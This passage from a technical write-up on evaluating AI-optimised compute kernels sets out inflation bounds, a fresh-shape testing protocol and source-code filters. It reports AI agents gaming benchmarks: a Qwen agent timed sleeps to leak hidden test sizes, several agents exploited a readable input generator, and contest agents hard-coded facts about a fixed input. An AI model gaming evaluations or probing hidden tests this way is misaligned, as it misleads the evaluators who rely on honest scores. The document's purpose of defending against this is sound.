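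### How much a program can gain by naming sizes

Gallego also proves that on an unpredictable axis, a program gains little by naming individual configurations. The result uses the same model as the general bounds on score inflation, in which the measured configurations are independent random draws. The expected inflation, meaning the measured score minus the true score, is at most

2σL × √(μ_max / N)

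- σ is the most by which the program's score on any one configuration can differ from a reference score.
- L is the number of configurations the program names in its code.
- μ_max is the probability of the single most likely configuration.
- N is the number of configurations drawn.

Special code for a size inflates the score only if that size comes up more often in the benchmark than it should. In N draws, a size with probability p should come up Np times, and the actual count is typically within √(Np) of that. As a share of the draws, this error is at most √(μ_max / N). The program can have special code for L sizes, and each can inflate the score by up to 2σ times this error, because the program may be better than the reference by σ at that size and worse by σ everywhere else.

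Here is the bound for a benchmark of 20 draws, assuming that all values on an axis are equally likely:

| Axis | Possible values | Values named in the code | Bound on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moduli of three standard schemes (3,329, 12,289 and 8,380,417) | 3 | 3 | 0.77σ |
| Powers of two from 1 to 8,192 | 14 | 14 | 1.67σ |
| Sizes with no pattern | 100,000 | 14 | 0.02σ |

Inflation can never exceed 2σ, so the bound for powers of two promises almost nothing, while the one for 100,000 sizes is very tight.

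Gallego suggests drawing sizes on a logarithmic scale from a window of about 100,000 values. This makes small sizes more likely, so μ_max can be much higher than Gallego's estimate of about 1 in 100,000. If the window ran from 1 to 100,000, the size 1 alone would come up about 6% of the time. Between 128 and 8,192, the most likely size has a probability of about 0.19%, which raises the bound for 14 named sizes to 0.27σ. That is still much better than a list of powers of two.

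### Ranges and general patterns

The bound's main gap is that it applies only to programs that name individual configurations. A kernel can instead branch on a range, such as "if the width is at most 1,024", which covers a thousand widths at once. Gallego simulated both strategies with 25,600 equally likely configurations and the same amount of feedback. Sorting the configurations into equally likely ranges produced about 47 times as much inflation as naming them one at a time.

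A branch on a single dimension has a similar effect. For example, ten branches on the number of rows would cover all 1,000 of Su and colleagues' matrix shapes. The tester should therefore make each dimension unpredictable rather than rely on the number of combinations.

A kernel can also be overfitted to the measured sizes without containing any code that checks for them. Opus limited the blocks in its fluid-flow kernel to 64 threads, which helped mainly on the smallest measured grid. A hard-to-guess held-out size does not prevent this kind of overfitting, but timing the kernel on new shapes can reveal it if some of them fall in the ranges where the kernel is slow. It is therefore sensible to divide the domain into ranges and draw a few shapes from each.

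### A protocol for fresh shapes

These precautions fit into a procedure with five steps:

1. Before the search starts, publish the declared domain, the sampling rule, the number of shapes, the baseline and the criteria for passing.
2. Once the optimiser has submitted its final kernel, choose a random seed and draw the shapes. Add the boundary shapes that a correctness test needs.
3. Run the tests without returning any of the scores to the optimiser.
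4. Retire the shapes as soon as anyone outside the test has seen a result from them.
5. Publish the shapes, the seed, the generator and the result at every shape.

Fixing the rule first also restrains the tester, who could otherwise keep drawing until the results looked right.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 722 CPU and GPU kernels, is the closest working example. Each kernel has a declared range of sizes, and the judge uses a secret seed to draw the sizes and array contents for each test. Feedback during the search and the final grade use different seeds. Both seeds exist before the search begins, so the scheme depends on keeping them secret. Drawing the grading seed after submission removes the risk that it leaks to the optimiser.

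One agent, running the open model Qwen3.8-27B, tried to find out the hidden sizes. The scoring tool returned only a speedup, so the agent submitted code that slept for a time calculated from the size and another hidden parameter, hoping to work out both from the reported speedup. This could have revealed only the inputs used for feedback, because the final grade used a different seed. The agent's final answer ran at about the same speed as the baseline.

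Publishing the sampling rule is safe only if the rule covers the whole domain, including the input values. In another of Budanaz and colleagues' tasks, the program had to find the first number in an array above a threshold. The agents could read an input generator that always placed the only such number between 40% and 70% of the way through. The final answers from 7 of 12 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B and 5 of 9 by Kimi-K2.7 searched that range first, which gives the wrong answer if there is an earlier match. New array lengths would not have exposed them, because the range scales with the length. The judge caught them with a generator that always placed a match earlier in the array.

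A public generator doesn't make fresh draws useless, as the QR audit by Fountoulakis and colleagues showed.

Fixed public seeds give much weaker protection than seeds the optimiser cannot predict. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* describes a contest that at first graded every kernel on one fixed input. One entrant's agents hard-coded facts about that input, such as the token's position in the text, which was always 137. Partway through, the organisers switched to three inputs generated from new seeds. The entrant read the new grader and concluded that 6 of the agents' 10 shortcuts would have failed. But the new seeds were also fixed and public, so an optimiser could have hard-coded facts about the three new inputs.

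Withholding the held-out scores need not make the final kernels much slower, because the optimiser still gets feedback on the measured shapes. Budanaz and colleagues tested different limits on scores and submissions, using 40 small C loops on a CPU. Agents that received no scores produced code that ran at 0.88 times the speed of code from agents with unlimited scores and submissions. With unlimited scores but only one graded submission, the figure was 0.97 or 0.98, depending on the model. Their equivalence test had a margin of 20%, so a small slowdown remains possible.

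Retiring the shapes is necessary because even a pass or fail result provides information that the next search can use. Limiting submissions slows the loss of secrecy. *MetaKernelBench* (2026), for example, allows ten submissions with feedback before a separate final evaluation. But a leaderboard that reuses its hidden shapes for months will still reveal a lot about them. Gao and colleagues include refreshed inputs as an optional defence in their benchmark for Huawei chips.

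### Secrecy, reproducibility and fairness

Younesian and colleagues chose to keep their unseen configurations permanently secret, which protects the shapes but prevents outsiders from checking the results. A tester who retires each set after use can publish it, and then only has to draw another set and time the baseline again. Others can then replay every failure, as they can with the audit by Fountoulakis and colleagues.

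Entrants also have to trust that the organiser didn't choose a seed to favour someone. The organiser can avoid this problem by announcing in advance that the seed will come from a public source of random numbers at a stated time after the deadline.

Every entry in a contest should run on the same shapes. Suppose that the logarithm of an entry's speedup has a standard deviation of 0.3 from shape to shape. If each entrant gets a separate random set of 20 shapes, the choice of shapes alone typically shifts an entry's geometric mean by about 7%. In the contest with the fixed token position, the sixth- and eighth-place entries were within 0.4% of the seventh. A shared set removes much of this chance variation, but not all, because a shape may suit one kernel better than another. On a leaderboard that never closes, the organisers can draw a new set each month and run the leading older entries on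 it too.

Limits on submissions are hard to enforce. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reports some evidence that entrants in a series of image-recognition contests used several accounts to get around the limit, though the organisers could not prove it. If the organisers of a kernel contest return no held-out scores before the deadline, entrants can't use extra accounts to learn about the shapes. Extra accounts still give an entrant more chances of a lucky result, so the organisers could run the top few entries on a second set of shapes before naming a winner.

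Benchmark organisers should publish the domain of shapes and keep secret only the particular shapes drawn from it. An entrant who doesn't know the domain can't tell useful specialisation from overfitting, and may spend weeks on sizes outside it.

### Searching the code for size comparisons

A text search for branches that compare a size or other setting with a constant takes seconds and needs no GPU. Gallego recommends it as a first filter and reports that it flags every winning kernel that gamed the benchmark through an explicit check. It should also flag four of the seven scientific kernels that failed at a new size, including the two serious failures, GPT-5.5's Fourier transform and Opus's sampler.

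Searching the source for size comparisons will also flag good kernels, such as Gemini's sampler, because a guard on shape is itself a size comparison. In their own audit, Li and colleagues sensibly use suspicious text in the source to guide tests, but not as proof against a kernel. If a kernel compares the width with 1,024, the tester should try 1,023, 1,024 and 1,025, as well as a width that matches none of its branches. The tester should report these results in a separate column from those for random shapes, because these sizes were chosen to make the kernel fail.

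The search can't find a missing mask, because the mistake is the absence of a comparison. It also won't find tile settings that suit only a few shapes, Opus's multiplication routine that ran out of registers, or Gemini's constant that was off by 5. An optimiser can write a size check in a form that the search doesn't recognise, such as bit operations that test whether a number is a power of two.

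A filter also has to be built and enforced. In the contest with the fixed token position, the entrant planned an automatic check for hard-coded constants but never built it. The entrant used an AI judge instead, and told it to allow the shortcuts. After banning them, the entrant added a script that rejects known shortcuts and new long decimal constants. The script could still miss a new shortcut that uses a short whole number, such as 137.
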